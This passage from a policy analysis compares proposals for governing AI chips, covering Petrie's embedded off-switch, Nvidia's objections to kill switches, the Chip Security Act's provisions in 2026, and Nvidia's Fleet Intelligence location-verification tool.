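Ansari rates Petrie's blocks the same as flexHEG, as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari considers redundancy the blocks' strength and exposure their weakness, because they are spread across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. Ansari adds the two estimates, so a project started in April 2026 would reach wide use between late 2031 and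 early 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few firms that governments can easily regulate.

Ansari also thinks governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for chips that inspectors can visit, but it would do little about smuggled chips in unknown places, which are a main reason for wanting an off-switch.

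### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia had rejected the idea of an off-switch a month before Petrie's paper. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia responded in English and Chinese with a post that MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He had to persuade both Chinese officials who suspected that Nvidia's chips contained hidden controls and American policymakers who wanted to require them.

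In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber says the company's chips have no such features and never should. GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Reber argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a way to attack all of them, and compares including one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

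The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted users' communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argues that the mere existence of government access made people trust such systems less.

The comparison is only partly fair to Petrie's design. Unlike the Clipper chip, which gave officials access to what people said, an off-switch gives its controller no access to the owner's data. Petrie's design is also public, so it is not the "secret backdoor" that Nvidia condemns. But Nvidia's warning about single points of failure does apply to the issuer, because thousands of blocks cannot protect an owner if someone destroys the signing keys or the issuer refuses to sign.

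Nvidia's point about consent is harder to answer. In its post, Nvidia accepts features such as remote wiping on phones because they are optional and the user controls them, but an off-switch would be useless against a chip's owner if the owner could disable it.

Supporters of security features for chips have mostly cited smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) also urged lawmakers to back technical measures that detect and prevent smuggling. These are reasons to know where a chip is, but they don't require anyone to be able to switch it off. They therefore don't answer Nvidia's strongest objections, though they make those objections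 less relevant.

### The Chip Security Act

Export controls depend on officials being able to tell when a buyer in one country passes chips on to another, but Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to find out. The Chip Security Act is meant to provide one. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with bipartisan support.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defines a chip security mechanism as any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" or physical mechanism. That could cover a location check, a tamper-proof seal or an off-switch. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee added regular inspections and certifications by American companies as examples, neither of which requires changing the chip.

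On 26 March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's version and compares them with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of the Act | Within 1 year |
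| The Commerce Department must assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce orders those mechanisms | Must | May, within 2 years of the assessment |
| Commerce must set rules for reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |

Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks these periods are far too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. An amendment filed in August 2025 already included the one-year deadline for exported chips (House Rules Committee, 2025), so any such pressure came early. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", since owners who can predict a visit can move the evidence first.

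The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

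Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself because he is recalling private conversations about his own bill. It became more believable at the end of the month, when Nvidia required some customers to use a location tool.

Supporters hope to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, Rehman described the Act as still under negotiation, with the final text due in December.

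The Act's prospects then improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report on 3 December that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Lawmakers on his committee want the bills included in the final defense package.

### What the text requires and allows

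The March 2026 version mainly requires that a mechanism allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. If the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, Commerce must receive a report. These clauses do not require anyone to disable the chip, so a smuggled chip that failed its location check could keep training models.

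The clause on stronger mechanisms gives Commerce much more discretion. Commerce could require any mechanism that its assessment identified and it considered appropriate, and the definition of a mechanism includes firmware. The clause does not limit what a mechanism may do to the owner's work or set an end date for the requirement.

It does contain two limits of a different kind. One is the two-year period, which was a deadline when the text said that Commerce "shall" act within it. Now that the text says "may", the period looks more like a window, after which Commerce could no longer use this clause. If the Act became law in December 2026 and Commerce took all the time allowed, the window would close in December 2030. Commerce might still be able to impose similar conditions through its ordinary export powers.

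The other limit is that the stronger mechanisms apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Suppose the company's chips arrive at its data centre in Malaysia in 2028. A requirement that Commerce issues in 2030 would not normally apply to them if they stay there, but it could if the company sold them to a neighbour. This protects existing owners much as a loosen-only ratchet does, because stricter requirements apply mainly to later shipments.

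The protection could fail if the mechanism the company received in 2028 could be updated. A later update might let a firmware location check lock the chip, and the quoted clauses would forbid neither this update nor a rollback. Commerce would want to know if an owner tampered with a chip by reinstalling firmware from before the location check, but only a rollback counter would prevent the reinstallation.

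Critics point to another passage that brings the Act closer to an off-switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* quotes the Senate bill, which would have the Commerce and Defense Departments study "methods to modify the functionality of covered integrated circuit products". Slowing or disabling a chip would fit that description. The study alone would not give anyone the power to do this, but if the final law included both the study and the House committee's clause on stronger mechanisms, Commerce could study a remote lock and then require it on later exports.

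The Center also warns that the rules would affect chips that stay in the United States. The main requirement covers only chips that go abroad, and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept that limit, but manufacturers sell the same chips at home, including to the military. An enemy who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate those chips or even shut them down. The danger depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses, because firmware that can halt a chip creates a new way into it, and having an inspector check serial numbers does not.

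### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency. Nvidia said the tool, which it introduced in 2025, already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, though many of those belong to other kinds of company or came from other makers.

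The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as software that uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

The time a chip takes to answer a server's message can help show where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the answer arrives in that time, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another machine can answer in its place.

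Real networks add delays, so the estimate is rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

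An operator that refuses may lose business. Cloud providers must reportedly join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This pressure comes from outside the chip, so an operator that left the programme would still have working chips but might find it harder to buy more.

Nvidia can argue that this is consistent with its August 2025 post, because the customer knows about the tool and Nvidia presents it as a way to check chips, not to disable them. But the post defended optional software, and these customers are now required to run the tool. The requirement also partly supports the Chinese regulators' concern about tracking. Nvidia could change the tool with each new version, and customers required to run it will probably have to accept those changes.

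### From location to permission

A location check gives people information to act on, while an off-switch stops the chip directly, whatever the reason. Owners therefore have more need of the limits that flexHEG's designers proposed when a chip has an off-switch than when it only has a location check.

| Measure | What happens without a valid check | Who can change the check later | Which of the four limits it has |
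|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Nobody, on chips already made | Expiry, which works against the owner. No rollback counter or ratchet is needed for fixed logic, and there is no baseline |
| Chip Security Act, main clauses of March 2026 | Commerce receives a report | Commerce, mainly for later exports | None on the chip itself |
| Fleet Intelligence | Auditors or Nvidia may investigate | Nvidia | None, though the tool only checks chips |

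The lack of a baseline matters little in the last two rows, because neither measure takes away any computing. It would matter once operating licences depended on a successful location check. That would need no new invention, because Petrie already suggested in a 2024 design that a licence application might include the chip's location, and a regulator could use results from a tool like Fleet Intelligence to decide which chips' licences to renew.

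Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. How much power the bill creates will depend on whether a chip without a licence could keep working alone or in a small cluster, which would amount to a baseline, or would stop altogether. It will also depend on how long a licence lasts and who can refuse one, which the bill would have to specify.

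Location errors would also do more harm. If Fleet Intelligence places a lawful data centre 20 miles from its true position, on the wrong side of a border, the operator can correct the mistake with an inspection while its chips keep running. If the chips needed a licence that depended on the same estimate, they could stop before the inspection.
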